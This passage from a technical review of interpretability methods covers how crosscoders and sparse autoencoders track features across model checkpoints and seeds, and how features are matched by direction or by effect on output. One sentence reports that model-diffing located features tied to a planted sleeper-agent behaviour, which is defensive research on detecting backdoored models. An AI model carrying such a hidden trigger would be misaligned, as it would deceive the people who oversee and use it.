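Minder and colleagues examine false absences in a crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They call a feature "chat-only" if its decoder norm in the base model is at most a fifth of its norm in the chat model. They identify two ways a concept shared by both models can end up in this group.

In the first, complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak but real contribution. Suppose a feature fires at strength 1 and contributes a vector of length $c$ in one model. A decoder norm of $d$ gives a loss of $(c - d)^2 + \lambda d$, which is lowest at $d = c - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $c$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature that contributes 1 in one model and 0.2 in another gets decoder norms of 0.8 and 0, so it looks exclusive to the first model. In a crosscoder over checkpoints, the same effect would date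 births too late and deaths too early.

In the second, latent decoupling, a chat-only entry represents the same concept as one or more base entries. This is the splitting in the first row of the table. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

Their test, latent scaling, checks whether a chat-only feature is exclusive to the chat model. It takes the feature's contribution to the chat model and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations, then the multiple that best fits the chat model's. If the feature is exclusive, the ratio of the first multiple to the second should be close to zero. To find the cause of a high ratio, they repeat the fit on two parts of the base activation. A good fit to the part that the crosscoder failed to rebuild indicates shrinkage, while a good fit to the part that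 other features rebuilt indicates decoupling. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features failed the test.

The remedy is to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations in each batch of text. BatchTopK reduces shrinkage because it does not directly push small decoder norms towards zero. It also discourages decoupling because it limits the number of activations. In the table, separate entries for the two checkpoints need 200 activations, while the record with three entries needs only 150 and is just as accurate. Most of the chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test.

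Minder and colleagues then checked the ranking by norm against behaviour. They added features' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model and measured how close the predictions came to those of the real chat model. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the half of the features that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap near the start of a reply, while adding the other half closed 6%. In the crosscoder with the ordinary penalty, ranking by norm did not identify the more important features.

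BatchTopK is biased towards shared features. It selects a feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each of two models over one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. When Minder and colleagues selected features independently for each model, they obtained more chat-only features, but also more decoupling. BatchTopK also does not show whether a chat-only feature is new or is an old feature whose firing pattern has changed, which they call a significant limitation.

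### Why exclusive features are harder to interpret

Features exclusive to one model also behave differently from shared ones. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned versions of a Claude model, the exclusive features fired about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to passages that seemed unrelated to each other.

Experiments on artificial data suggest that a shortage of dictionary entries is the likely reason exclusive features fire more often than shared ones. With 450 true features and 4,096 entries, the two kinds fired equally often, but with 700 true features and 1,024 entries, the exclusive ones fired more. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in both models, so sharing doubles the net benefit of any feature whose error reduction outweighs its penalty. When entries are scarce, an exclusive feature therefore gets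 one only if it covers more material, which makes it a mixture.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced this competition by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared features. These had identical decoder vectors in both models and a much lower penalty. The exclusive features then fired less often, and most became interpretable. When they compared a sleeper agent with the model it came from, they linked about 90% of the exclusive features to the planted behaviour.

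Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) go further in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* by also reserving entries for each model, with the decoder vectors for the other model fixed at zero. They note that exact zeros almost never occur in ordinary crosscoders. Even the 500 features most biased towards one of their two models had an average relative decoder norm of 0.89, so their decoder vectors were still about an eighth as long in the other model. On artificial data, reserving entries recovered more of the features that were truly exclusive to one model, but also produced more false positives.

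That design would be awkward for a training run, because each stretch of consecutive checkpoints over which a feature might exist would need its own reserved dictionary entries. With 32 checkpoints, there are 528 possible stretches.

### Births and deaths in a crosscoder

The same competition probably affects the feature lifetimes measured with crosscoders. Learning a feature reduces the error at every checkpoint where the feature is present, so a dictionary with too few entries will favour a feature present at 20 checkpoints over an equally strong one present at two. The finding that most emergent features persist is therefore partly a result of which features the crosscoder learns. The choice of checkpoints also matters, since a feature that lasts from step 1,000 to step 9,000 is counted at nine checkpoints, while an equally long-lived one that lasts from step 120,000 to step 128,000 is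 counted at no more than one. The replication with 16 checkpoints does not test this effect, because it dropped every second checkpoint and so left the proportions of early and late checkpoints nearly unchanged.

A decoder norm can rise from near zero for several reasons. The network may have learned a new feature, or it may have had the feature all along while the crosscoder used a different entry for it at earlier checkpoints. The feature may also have started to fire on more text, because the decoder norm depends on both the feature's strength and the share of the entry's tokens on which it is present. In the third row of the table, the norm was 0.5 even though the feature was at full strength wherever it fired.

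Shrinkage is probably a minor cause in the study of Pythia. Ge and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.3 and scaled activations to an average length of about 28, so the penalty should erase only contributions below about 0.15, or somewhat more for features that fire often. Splitting is the greater concern. A researcher can check for it by looking for another entry whose norm falls as the new entry's norm rises and whose direction is similar at the changeover. This search would identify the three features that responded to repeated text as a single, longer-lasting feature.

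Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found nearly equal numbers of features exclusive to each of the two models they compared, and these features often fired in similar contexts. In artificial data, they produced the same symmetry by making the same features fire at somewhat different times in the two models. If a crosscoder trained across checkpoints finds nearly equal numbers of feature births and deaths, with similar meanings, many of them may therefore be single features whose firing patterns changed.

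The evidence is stronger for the wave of new features around step 1,000 than for the birth of any individual feature. Ge and colleagues found the wave in every network seed and corpus they tried, and there is no obvious reason for feature splitting to concentrate at that point. A claim that a single feature appeared late needs the additional checks.

### Forgetting in continual learning

Decoder norms can also show what happens to old features when a network learns a series of tasks. Such networks often lose the ability to do earlier tasks, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) studied this with crosscoders in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*. They trained a small image model on five tasks in turn, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of object, such as dogs and trucks. They then trained one crosscoder, with 192 features of which six could be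 active at once, on the five checkpoints saved after the tasks. They repeated the experiment with four seeds.

A feature can become less useful if it fades (its vector gets shorter), overlaps more with other features, or turns away from the direction that the classifier uses. Masip and colleagues followed the five most important features of each task. As accuracy on old tasks fell, the decoder norms of these features generally fell too, while overlap changed little. The norms rose after the second task, probably because that task used many of the same features as the first.

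To distinguish fading from turning, they built a new classifier for each old task from the later decoder vectors, weighting each feature by its original importance. If the features had only turned, this classifier should have restored the lost accuracy. It did for the first task but helped only marginally with the others, which suggests that fading was the main cause. When a single classifier had to handle all the classes, overlap contributed more to the loss of accuracy.

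How Masip and colleagues selected features probably exaggerates the fading. They ranked features partly by the dot product between each feature's decoder vector and the classifier's weights, which favoured features whose norms were high just after their own task. That choice alone would produce some later decline. A falling norm could also mean that a feature kept its full strength but fired on fewer of the images that its dictionary entry covers. The rebuilt classifier uses the same decoder vectors, so it cannot show whether this happened. Masip and colleagues call the results preliminary and have not yet tested how much they would change with a different crosscoder.

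## Whether features belong to the network or to the dictionary

Every method so far tracks features from a dictionary. If a feature is missing from a second dictionary trained on the same checkpoint with a different seed, its disappearance at a later checkpoint may not reflect a change in the network. Researchers can measure how often retraining alone makes features disappear by keeping the network fixed and retraining only the dictionary.

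### Retraining the dictionary with a new seed

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared TopK SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights. They matched features one-to-one twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. By this rule, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features, and two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia-160M shared 42%.

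Many of the features without a partner were still easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description was about 87% accurate at predicting whether the feature fired on a passage. The feature assigned to it in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.10 and seemed to fire on characters inside longer words.

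Training more dictionaries only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features still appeared in none of the other eight, and the best-fitting curve for this share levelled off above zero. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features that the model really uses. The problem also occurs outside language models. In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) found that 53% of sufficiently active features in a transformer trained on health records recurred in at least two of three SAEs.

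Training SAEs from the same seed can hide how much their features depend on it. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of the Gemma 2 SAEs that these SAEs all started from the same seed. They think the matches Balagansky and colleagues found between layers probably depend on that shared seed.

### How often a feature reappears

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured seed dependence for individual features. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature $i$ of one SAE, they counted how many of the other $N = 95$ contained a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. If $X_i$ of them did, the feature's estimated reappearance probability is

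$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{N}$$

On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the dictionaries, but most features were closer to one extreme or the other. About 52% were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the dictionaries. About 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Unstable features often responded to spelling, such as words beginning with "Tor", while stable ones more often responded to phrases such as "so as to". Gerasimov and colleagues also removed a random set of stable features from the SAE's reconstruction and, separately, a set of unstable features four times as large. Removing the stable set raised GPT-2's prediction loss much more, even though the unstable set fired about 1.6 times as often in total. Stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average,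 and unstable ones on 0.18%.

These matches are based only on the features' directions. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) found that in vision models, removing a feature and removing its match had nearly the same effect on the output for only 12% to 70% of matched pairs, depending on the setting.

### Why the shares range from 30% to 75%

The average reappearance probability is also the expected share of one dictionary's features that have a match in another, so it can be compared with Paulo and Belrose's figures.

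| | Llama 3 8B | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Paulo and Belrose | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
| Activations | Feedforward layer | Feedforward layer | Residual stream |
| Dictionary size | About 131,000 | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Weights that must match | Encoder and decoder | Encoder and decoder | Decoder |
| Features matched | 30% | 42% | About 75% |

Paulo and Belrose's rule is stricter because it also requires the encoder to match. Both teams tried one-to-one assignment and best-match search and got nearly the same results, so the choice between them matters little. Both teams also used a threshold of 0.7, so the threshold does not explain the gap, although a higher one would lower all three figures.

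Dictionary size probably explains some of the gap. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less, but this does not always hold. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, going from 16,384 to 65,536 features raised the share of unstable features from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M but lowered it from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2. Differences in training length should have narrowed the gap, because longer training increases overlap and Paulo and Belrose trained their Pythia SAEs on eight times as many tokens as Gerasimov and colleagues did. Neither study changed one factor at a time between these set-ups, so how much each factor contributes is unknown.

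Stability also depends on the type of SAE. With a ReLU encoder and a penalty on the sum of the code, 81% of features were stable and only 0.3% unstable. But this SAE explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with about as many active features. A researcher can therefore make a dictionary more reproducible by accepting a worse description of the network.

### Atomic features

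A network could have definite features even if the learned dictionary depends on the seed. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atoms" from a large fixed set. They prove that if the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations, any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces the activations exactly needs more active features than the atomic dictionary on some inputs, and any smaller one needs at least twice as many.

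A real SAE is usually too small to contain every atom. Number the atoms from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the probability that atom $i$ is active. Peng and colleagues prove that a well-trained dictionary of $m$ features recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m), \qquad T(m) = \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

Here $T(m)$ is the total probability of the atoms beyond the first $m$, and $C$ is a constant. The proof also requires the right sparsity and assumes that no atoms always occur together.

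Suppose $p_i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$ and $C$ is 1. The tail $T(m)$ is then roughly proportional to $1/m$, so the condition becomes $1/i^2 \ge 1/m$, or $i \le \sqrt{m}$. This guarantees only that a dictionary of 16,384 features contains the 128 most common atoms. The guarantee is weak, but simulated SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms.

On this account, common atoms should reappear with any seed, while rarer ones may depend on chance. Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. For Gemini embeddings, the share of features with a matching decoder direction was:

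| Dictionary size | In a same-size dictionary with another seed | In every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

In the last row, just over half of the features fail to persist in larger dictionaries. Retraining alone, rather than the increase in size, could account for most of this loss, because 45.5% of features also have no match in a dictionary of the same size. More common features were also more likely to persist. For dictionary sizes from 16,384 to 65,536, persistent features were more common than non-persistent ones in 80% to 92% of pairwise comparisons.

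Reproducibility across seeds is only a minimum requirement, though. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, gives the same directions every time because it has no random start, but few researchers would call them the network's features. A stricter test is to change the text used to train the dictionary. Between different text collections, 26% to 59% of SAE directions matched, compared with a median of 1% for principal components.

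Peng and colleagues did not test the theory on checkpoints. If it holds across checkpoints, a feature could seem new merely because it had become common enough for the dictionary to include it.

### Dictionaries of untrained networks

A feature can also reflect the structure of the text rather than anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with random weights, including Pythia's own step-0 checkpoint. They had a language model describe a sample of features, then tested how well the descriptions predicted where the features fired. The scores for trained and random networks were often similar, especially in the larger models. When every occurrence of a token received a fresh random vector,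 the scores dropped to about chance.

Part of the explanation may be that random weights preserve sparse structure. Suppose an input $x$ is a sum of sparse features, so that $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are their directions and $z$ their strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions are new, but the features fire on the same inputs as before. Real layers are nonlinear, but in small simulations random networks seemed to preserve this structure or even strengthen it. The random networks' features were simpler, though. They mostly fired on one or a few tokens and, unlike those of trained networks, did not become more varied in deeper layers.

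Reproducibility is a better test than interpretability of whether features belong to the network or to the dictionary. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features collapsed, although descriptions of the features could still score highly.

Both results affect studies that begin at step 0. An interpretable feature at that step is not evidence that the network has learned anything. The step-0 dictionary may also be much less reproducible than later ones, in which case many of its features would fail to match at the next checkpoint however little the network changed. This could account for some of the rapid turnover that Stecher and colleagues found in the first 1,000 steps. It is unclear how much, because they matched features by firing pattern, whereas the test on GPT-2 compared directions.

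### A baseline from one checkpoint

The turnover between two checkpoints means little until a researcher compares it with the turnover between two dictionaries of the same checkpoint. Suppose 60% of features have a match at the next checkpoint. This suggests that 40% died. But suppose that only 75% have a match when the researcher retrains the dictionary on the original checkpoint. A feature then needs two things to match over time: the network must still have it, and the new dictionary must find it. If these are independent and a share $s$ of the features survive,

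$$0.60 = s \times 0.75 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s = 0.80$$

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 features survive to a later checkpoint, and the new dictionary finds 600 of them. It then appears that 400 features died, although only 200 did. If the match rate between seeds had been 60%, 600 matches would be expected even if every feature had survived, so there would be no evidence of any deaths.

The independence assumption is doubtful, because the features a dictionary misses are often rare, and rare features may also be less likely to survive. Without the assumption, the same figures only place the real death rate between 15% and 40%. If the network kept all of the 250 features that the new dictionary would have missed anyway, then 850 survived. If it lost all 250, then only the 600 matched features survived.

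To narrow this range, a researcher can train several dictionaries on each checkpoint and calculate turnover only for features that reappear in nearly all of that checkpoint's dictionaries. New dictionaries rarely miss these features, so a failed match is much better evidence that the network changed. The result would leave out many rare features, because it covers only reproducible ones.

Seed dependence also accumulates along a lineage. If every feature had an independent 75% chance of a match at each link, only 18% of lineages would survive six links, even in a network that never changed. If three quarters of the features always matched and the rest never did, 75% would survive. The average match rate is the same in both cases, so a study of lineages has to estimate how likely each individual feature is to reappear.

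The baseline must use the same matching rule, threshold, dictionary size and training length as the comparison between checkpoints. If all the checkpoints' dictionaries start from one seed but the baseline uses two, the shared start could raise the match rate between checkpoints and hide real turnover. The baseline also needs measuring at each checkpoint, because reproducibility probably changes as the network learns. For firing patterns, a rough baseline is the 84% of GPT-2 features that Yeung matched across seeds, although Stecher and colleagues used a different model and different SAEs.

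Another option is to make the dictionaries more reproducible before matching them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new dictionary with the features that reappeared most often. After brief training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable features. Some features became less reproducible during this training, which suggests that unstable directions also help with reconstruction.

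### Do persistent features matter more?

Seed dependence could also explain why persistent features seem important. Features that every dictionary finds are easier to match from checkpoint to checkpoint, and in GPT-2 they also matter more to the prediction loss. Persistence and importance could therefore be correlated even if lasting through training does not make a feature important.

For example, suppose a network has 100 features and keeps all of them throughout training. Half of them appear in every dictionary, and removing any one raises the loss by 0.02 nats. The other half each have a 30% chance of a match at each checkpoint, and removing any one raises the loss by 0.002 nats. Only 0.8% of the second half would match four times in a row, so nearly all of the lineages that last come from the first half. A researcher would find that persistent features are about ten times as important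 as the rest, even though the network kept every feature for the same length of time.

Stecher and colleagues ran several controls, but none rules this out. The non-persistent roots came from the same layers as the persistent features but were not matched to them for firing rate or reproducibility. The leaves matched the persistent features in firing rate, but not in their place in the hierarchy.

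They also repeated the study with three more initialisations of the smaller model and two of the larger one, but did not specify whether the new seeds were for the network or the dictionary. The number of persistent features varied by at most 12%, and the difference in importance between persistent features and non-persistent roots reappeared in every run of the larger model. The pattern is therefore reliable, but the confound would also recur, because the most reproducible features would form the longest lineages in every run. The match rate between two dictionaries of the same checkpoint would be a direct check, but their account of these controls does not include it.

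Stecher and colleagues trained each SAE on no more than about 256,000 activations, which may make their SAEs especially sensitive to the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues' shortest training run used 10 million activations, and it left a larger share of features unstable than longer training did. Stecher and colleagues repeated the study with an SAE trained for longer, but although longer training makes dictionaries more alike, it doesn't establish how alike they are.

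On the other hand, they excluded rarely active features, which probably removed many of the least reproducible ones. This reduces the problem but may not solve it, because Paulo and Belrose found that many features with no partner in other dictionaries fired more often than features with a partner in every dictionary.

Stecher and colleagues use persistence partly as a filter, to separate features that have been broad since step 1,000 from features that are broad at the end because of noise in SAE training. If the non-persistent roots include many features that are broad because of this noise, the difference in importance is partly a difference between features of the network and artefacts of the dictionary. Stecher and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. To test for this confound, a researcher could train several dictionaries on the final checkpoint and compare persistent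 and non-persistent features that have similar firing rates and similar probabilities of reappearing across dictionaries. If the difference in importance disappeared, reproducibility would explain it.

### Following a subspace instead

The space that features span may reappear even when the individual features do not. Suppose one dictionary has three features in a plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another has three in the same plane, at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The highest cosine between the two sets is 0.5, so no feature has a match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same plane.

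Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data. They created 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but features from the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. The dictionaries still agreed about the plane much better than chance. All 20 features were real by construction, so a feature that fails to reappear may still belong to the network.

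A simple measure of the overlap between two $r$-dimensional subspaces uses matrices $U$ and $V$, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning them:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\|U^{\top}V\|_F^2}{r}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared dot products between the two sets of columns. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles. It averages $r/d$ for random $r$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space, because projecting a unit vector onto such a subspace keeps, on average, $r/d$ of its squared length.

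In GPT-2, the unstable features were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones. Their effective rank, which measures how many dimensions a set of vectors substantially uses, was about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for the stable features. Two random 450-dimensional subspaces would have an overlap of 0.59, so a high overlap would not be impressive by itself.

Comparing dictionaries trained from different seeds gives better evidence. The main directions of one dictionary's unstable features described another dictionary's unstable features about as well as that dictionary's own main directions did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one dictionary worked almost as well on another. The unstable features therefore seem to occupy a particular region of the space. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature results from an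 arbitrary choice of directions within that region.

Following a subspace through training would avoid counting such choices as births and deaths of features. But the identified region contains about 1,600 features, far too many to tell when the network learned any one of them. A smaller subspace would be more informative, since the overlap expected by chance for two dimensions out of 768 is only 0.003. The researcher would need a reason to group certain features, though, and different groupings could produce different histories.

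Even a small subspace gives less information than a feature. A feature has one strength on each input and is usually zero, so a researcher can read the text on which it fires. A subspace has several coordinates, and almost every activation has some component in it. Tracking a subspace also misses changes inside it. For example, the three features of the earlier toy dictionary span the whole plane, so if training replaced them all with features for colours, the plane would stay the same. Using a subspace doesn't solve the problem of rotation either, because it rotates with the rest of the activation space.

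This trade-off is unnecessary for features that reappear with nearly every seed, since a researcher can follow them individually. For the others, a subspace can show whether a group of features stayed in the same region, but not when the network learned a particular concept.

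## Matching by effect on the network's output

Two dictionaries can divide the same activations differently, but the later layers process those activations in the same way whichever dictionary a researcher uses. Matching by effect therefore treats two features as the same if removing or adding each one changes the network's output in the same way. This is the strongest form of behavioural anchor. Most of the ablations in earlier sections measured the importance of features that researchers had already matched, but here researchers use the change in output to decide whether two features match.

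Suppose a feature has decoder direction $d_i$ and strength $z_i(x)$ on an activation $x$, and $F$ stands for the rest of the network. Removing the feature changes the output by

$$e_i(x) = F(x - z_i(x)\,d_i) - F(x)$$

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare two features by the average dot product of their effects, scaled to lie between −1 and 1:

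$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e_i \cdot e_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|e_i\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|e_j\|^2}}$$

If the later layers respond linearly, they act on a small change like a fixed matrix $J$, and the measure splits into two factors:

$$s_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\cos(Jd_i, Jd_j)$$

The first factor, $\rho_{ij}$, is the cosine between the two firing patterns, without subtracting their means. The second measures the angle between the two directions at the output, after the later layers have transformed them. Matching by effect thus combines firing pattern and direction. Features that never fire on the same inputs have a similarity of zero, even if each would change the output in the same direction.

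Removing features one at a time is slow. Yeung and Li both proposed matches by other means and used effects only to test them. *PLOT* (2026) uses effects to find matches, but it matches variables in an abstract causal model to places in a network rather than matching features between two dictionaries.

### The output test

Li worked with two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into one vector per patch. Li trained five SAEs from different seeds on one layer and matched their features one-to-one by decoder direction. Li then removed a feature and, separately, its match. If $\delta$ is the change in the model's output vectors after the first removal and $\delta'$ the change after the second, the output error is

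$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

where both sums run over every output vector of a set of images. A pair passes the output test if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the two effects differ by at most half the size of the first. A match with the right effect at half the strength just passes.

Li developed the test on one setting and then changed one thing at a time to get three more, with 2,560 pairs in each:

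| Setting | Features per SAE | Pairs that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 11 (development) | 6,144 | 1,038 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 | 70% |

Switching to the other model barely changed the share of pairs that pass, while moving to an earlier layer cut it sharply and halving the dictionary raised it. The choice of 0.25 as the bound does not affect the order of the settings. With a bound of 0.1, 7.5% of pairs pass at layer 6 and 61% pass with the half-size dictionary. With a bound of 0.5, the shares are 16% and 75%.

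No pair passed when the second SAE's decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. The random-decoder control is not very demanding, because in the 768 dimensions of these models, the closest of 6,144 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given feature. Removing it therefore subtracts something almost unrelated. In a more informative sanity check, Li copied each SAE and gave every feature in the copy another feature's encoder weights but left its decoder direction unchanged. All 640 pairs then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none passed.

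In the three main settings, every pair that passed had decoder and encoder cosines above 0.7. However, 208 of the 512 layer 6 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed.

A match could also fail because the second SAE splits the feature into several narrower ones. To test this, Li fitted a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features to the first feature's contribution and removed that sum instead. The number of passes rose only from 304 to 345 at layer 6, and from 1,790 to 1,852 with the half-size dictionary, so splitting explains few of the failures.

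An image encoder outputs a representation for a classifier or search system to use, so its output is further from behaviour than a language model's predictions are. Li repeated the test on the single vector that such a system would take as input, and 13% to 69% of pairs passed. Li also tried to name features after labelled objects in the images, to see whether those that pass keep their meaning. More than nine in ten features fit no label, so this remains unknown.

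### The layer error

Li found that a measurement at the edited layer predicts almost every outcome of the output test. On token $t$, the first feature contributes the vector $z_t d$ to the layer and its match contributes $z'_t d'$, where both directions have length 1. The layer error is the output error's formula applied to these contributions:

$$\frac{\sum_t \|z'_t d' - z_t d\|^2}{\sum_t \|z_t d\|^2} = \frac{\sum_t z_t'^2 + \sum_t z_t^2 - 2\,(d \cdot d')\sum_t z_t z'_t}{\sum_t z_t^2}$$

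Let $c$ be the cosine of the two directions and $\rho$ the cosine of the two firing patterns. Let $r$ be the ratio of their overall strengths, $\|z'\| / \|z\|$. Then $\sum_t z_t z'_t = \rho\, r \sum_t z_t^2$, and the fraction becomes

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Suppose two features are equally strong ($r$ = 1) and their directions have a cosine of 0.95. If their firing patterns have a cosine of 0.90, the layer error is 2 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.29, and the pair fails at a bound of 0.25. If the firing patterns have a cosine of 0.95, the error is 0.195 and the pair passes. But if the match is also 20% stronger ($r$ = 1.2), the error rises to 0.27 and the pair fails again.

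The error for a pair is smallest when the strength ratio is $r = c\rho$, which leaves an error of $1 - c^2\rho^2$. A pair can pass only if $c\rho$ is at least $\sqrt{0.75}$, or about 0.87. Several tracking studies use thresholds of 0.7 for direction or 0.5 for firing pattern, which accept many pairs that would fail this test.

On the first set of scoring images, the layer rule, which uses the layer error, put 34, 23 and 34 pairs on the wrong side of the bound in the three main settings. Each setting had 2,560 pairs, so the error rate was at most 1.3%. A rule that used only the cosines of the decoder and encoder directions was wrong on 57 to 86 pairs. Li added the layer rule after seeing the first results, which could have made it look better than it is, but it was wrong on only 27 to 42 pairs with new images and 32 to 38 with a new sample of features.

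The layer error predicts so well because both removals pass through the same later layers. If $a$ and $a'$ are the two contributions and the later layers act roughly like a matrix $J$, then

$$\epsilon \approx \frac{\sum \|J(a' - a)\|^2}{\sum \|Ja\|^2}$$

If $J$ stretched every direction equally, the stretching would cancel and the two errors would be equal. Real layers stretch some directions more than others, but the rule only has to put each pair on the correct side of 0.25, and few pairs are close to that threshold. At layer 6, only about 9% of pairs had an output error between 0.1 and 0.5.

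The output test also gave different results on the two halves of the scoring images for 28 to 46 pairs, so an internal rule could hardly have done much better.

Layer error predicts output error less exactly when more layers follow. The rank correlation between the two was 0.98 at layer 11, with one block left to run, and 0.86 at layer 6, with six left. One pair at layer 11 remained an exception on a third set of images, where its layer error was 0.178 and its output error was 0.451. The last block must therefore have amplified the difference between the contributions more than the contributions themselves.

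Within a fixed network, a researcher can nearly always replace this behavioural test with a comparison of activations, which is also much faster. At layer 6, computing the layer error took about 0.01 seconds per pair beyond the shared computation, while running the later layers took about 1.1 seconds.

### When the later layers change

This shortcut does not work across checkpoints. Dictionaries from different seeds are trained on the same network, but between two checkpoints the later layers also change. The effects to compare are then roughly $J_1 a_1$ and $J_2 a_2$, which can be quite different even when the contributions $a_1$ and $a_2$ are equal.

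Suppose a layer has two dimensions. At the earlier checkpoint, the layers after it use the first entry of its activation as the score for the token "court" and the second as the score for "judge". At the later checkpoint, they swap the two entries. A feature has strength 1 on the same legal texts at both checkpoints, and its direction at the earlier checkpoint is (1, 0). The last three columns show how removing the feature changes the scores for "court" and "judge", and the resulting output error.

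| Direction at the later checkpoint | Layer error | Effect at the earlier checkpoint | Effect at the later checkpoint | Output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0 |

In the first row, the feature has not changed within its own layer, but it fails the output test by a wide margin. In the second row, the feature has turned by 90 degrees, but it passes because the later layers have compensated. Matching by effect can therefore work under the kind of rotation that makes matching by direction fail, but it can report a change in a feature when only the later layers have changed.

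Even a harmless change in the later layers can make a match fail. If those layers become twice as responsive, removing the feature lowers the score for "court" by 2 instead of 1, and the output error is 1. The similarity that Suvorikova and colleagues define would still be 1, because it ignores the overall size of the effect. This similarity is a better measure for comparing checkpoints, provided that the researcher reports the change in size separately.

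One way to isolate the feature is to run both contributions through the same later layers, for example by removing first the old contribution and then the new one from the later network. The two effects would be equal in the first row of the table and different in the second. But the layer error is already a good predictor when the later layers are shared, so this version of the test would probably add little to an internal comparison. Between checkpoints, the full test mostly adds information about how the rest of the network has changed.

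### Relative Indirect Effect

Bayazit and colleagues let a crosscoder match the features and use effects only to measure when each feature matters. Their main task is subject–verb agreement. For a given beginning of a sentence, one next token is grammatically correct and another is wrong, and the measure of performance is

$$m = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{correct})$$

A feature's indirect effect (IE) is the change in $m$ when the feature is set to zero. Suppose the model gives the correct verb a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.2, so $m$ is −1.10. If both have a probability of 0.4 without the feature, $m$ rises to 0 and the IE is 1.10. A positive IE means the feature helped the model favour the correct verb.

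The Relative Indirect Effect, or RelIE, is each checkpoint's share of the total. For three checkpoints, it is

$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{|\text{IE}_1| + |\text{IE}_2| + |\text{IE}_3|}$$

Bayazit and colleagues estimate each feature's effect on the network's output from gradients instead of removing every feature, and they caution that this does not strictly guarantee a causal relationship.

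They applied the method to triplets of checkpoints from Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual model BLOOM-1B. In Pythia, accuracy on agreement rose from about 50%, which is chance, after 128 million training tokens to over 90% after 4 billion. Here are the RelIE values for some features from the triplet at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens:

| The feature responds to | 1B | 4B | 286B |
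|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
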